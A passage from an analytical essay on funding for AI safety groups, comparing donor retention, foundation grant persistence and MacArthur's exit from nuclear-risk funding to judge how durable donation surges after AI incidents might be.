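One difference is that the Trump administration kept introducing policies that the ACLU challenged in court. Each case gave donors a new reason to give and some evidence of how the ACLU was using their money. The ACLU also had better ways to keep people involved. Members expect to renew, monthly donors keep paying unless they cancel, and People Power, a programme launched in 2017, gave volunteers local political work. The Ice Bucket Challenge had asked for a single donation, with no obvious next step.

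These explanations are hard to separate because the ACLU had a hostile president and a large membership programme at the same time. Its income after Trump left office in January 2021 would be a better test of how much its donations depended on him.

AI safety groups had an opponent of their own in 2026, the super PAC network Leading the Future, and at least one donor said he started giving because of it. But some of the network's main donors had withdrawn by the autumn. A group that relies on an opponent to attract donations may find it harder to raise money if that opponent stops fighting.

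### How often donors and foundations return

In recent US fundraising surveys, only about one in five first-time donors gave to the same charity again the next year, compared with a little over two in five of all donors. At that rate, a charity that gains 1,000 new donors in a surge can expect about 200 of them to give the following year. Monthly giving helps because the donations continue until the donor cancels them.

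Foundations are much more likely than online donors to keep funding the same recipients. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used ten years of US tax forms to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to and from organisations involved in science and higher education. It found that 69% of funding relationships continued a year later, compared with 26% on online giving platforms.

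The longer a funder had supported a recipient, the more likely it was to continue. After two consecutive years of grants, the chance of another the next year was over 80%, and after seven years it was almost 90%. The median change in grant size was close to zero, even after seven years. A first grant from a foundation may therefore be worth far more than the amount given, because it can lead to years of further grants of about the same size.

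Shekhtman and colleagues describe these relationships as becoming more entrenched over time. That may be true, but the figures would look similar even if no relationship ever got stronger. Suppose half of all funders have a 95% chance of renewing each year and the other half have a 43% chance. In the first year, 69% renew. Most of the less committed funders soon drop out, so the renewal rate among those remaining rises to 79% in the second year and about 95% in the seventh. A new recipient therefore can't assume that keeping a funder through the first few years will make that funder more loyal.

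If a funder has a 90% chance of renewing each year, the chance that it renews five years in a row is only about 59% (0.9⁵). An AI safety group with one main funder can't plan around losses at that rate the way a university with hundreds of funders can.

### When nuclear-risk work lost its main funder

The MacArthur Foundation had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s and become the field's largest private funder. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final set of grants. It had recently focused on reducing the world's stocks of material for nuclear weapons, and an evaluation found no clear route to that goal. By rough estimates, private funding for nuclear-risk work was about $50 million a year with MacArthur and $30 million without it, a fall of about 40%.

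Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a strong test of whether public fear can replace a major funder. MacArthur was winding down its programme at the time, and Russian leaders hinted that they might use nuclear weapons. In a poll that March, close to half of Americans were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons.

The MacArthur Foundation kept to its decision to stop funding nuclear work, and no funder of similar size had replaced it by 2023. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge created funds that could support nuclear work, but these were much smaller. The film *Oppenheimer*, released in summer 2023, had a budget of about $100 million, roughly three times what private donors were spending each year to reduce nuclear risk.

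Frightened people may not have known where to give. Most nuclear policy groups wrote reports and advised officials, and few were set up to collect small donations from the public. Many people also see nuclear weapons as a matter for governments, so they may not have believed that a private donation would make a difference. Both problems also apply to AI risk.

AI safety depends even more on its largest funder than the nuclear field did. Coefficient provided about 70% of AI safety funding in 2025, while MacArthur provided about 40% of nuclear funding. If Coefficient left for a similar reason, the loss would be far too large for small donors to make up. AI safety has one advantage, which is that AI companies are creating many rich people who understand the subject and may care about it, whereas nuclear weapons created no comparable group of donors.

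### Where AI risk differs

The findings on timing probably apply to AI risk fairly well. People who give because of a news story do so within days, and half of the money given after a disaster arrives in the first month or so. MIRI first appealed for donations more than two months after its book came out, by which time a disaster charity would have collected most of its money. An AI safety group that wants donations from the public after an incident needs a simple appeal prepared beforehand, and a deadline would help.

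The size of the donor response to disasters is much less likely to carry over to AI safety. Disaster donors can picture someone receiving a tent or a meal, and tornado donors gave mainly when the victims lived in their own state. The known targets of the 2026 AI incidents were mostly organisations, and nobody needed rescuing. An AI safety group can fund research or political work that might prevent a future catastrophe, but donors may never find out whether it helped.

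The finding that new donations don't replace old ones may not apply either. It comes from whole populations of donors and thousands of charities, while small donors to AI safety have come largely from effective altruism, where many people decide in advance how much to give. Someone who already gives the 10% of income they pledged can support a new AI group only by giving less to something else or exceeding their pledge. A surge at one AI safety group could therefore reduce donations to another. Newcomers to the subject are less likely to have a fixed giving budget, so their donations are more likely to be additional.

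Retention rates are also unreliable for groups with so few donors. If 26% of MIRI's 195 new donors gave again, that would be about 50 donors, and one large gift could be larger than all the others combined. The foundation figures are more relevant to most AI safety organisations, but they mostly describe grants to universities and other established institutions, which rarely close or change their goals. MIRI has moved from research to campaigning, so a funder who liked its old work has less reason to renew.

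Disasters also differ from AI risk in that each one ends. If AI incidents happened every three months and each brought in donations that faded over 15 weeks, income could stay above normal for years even if no donor gave twice. This would look like lasting support, but income would return to normal about 15 weeks after the last incident.
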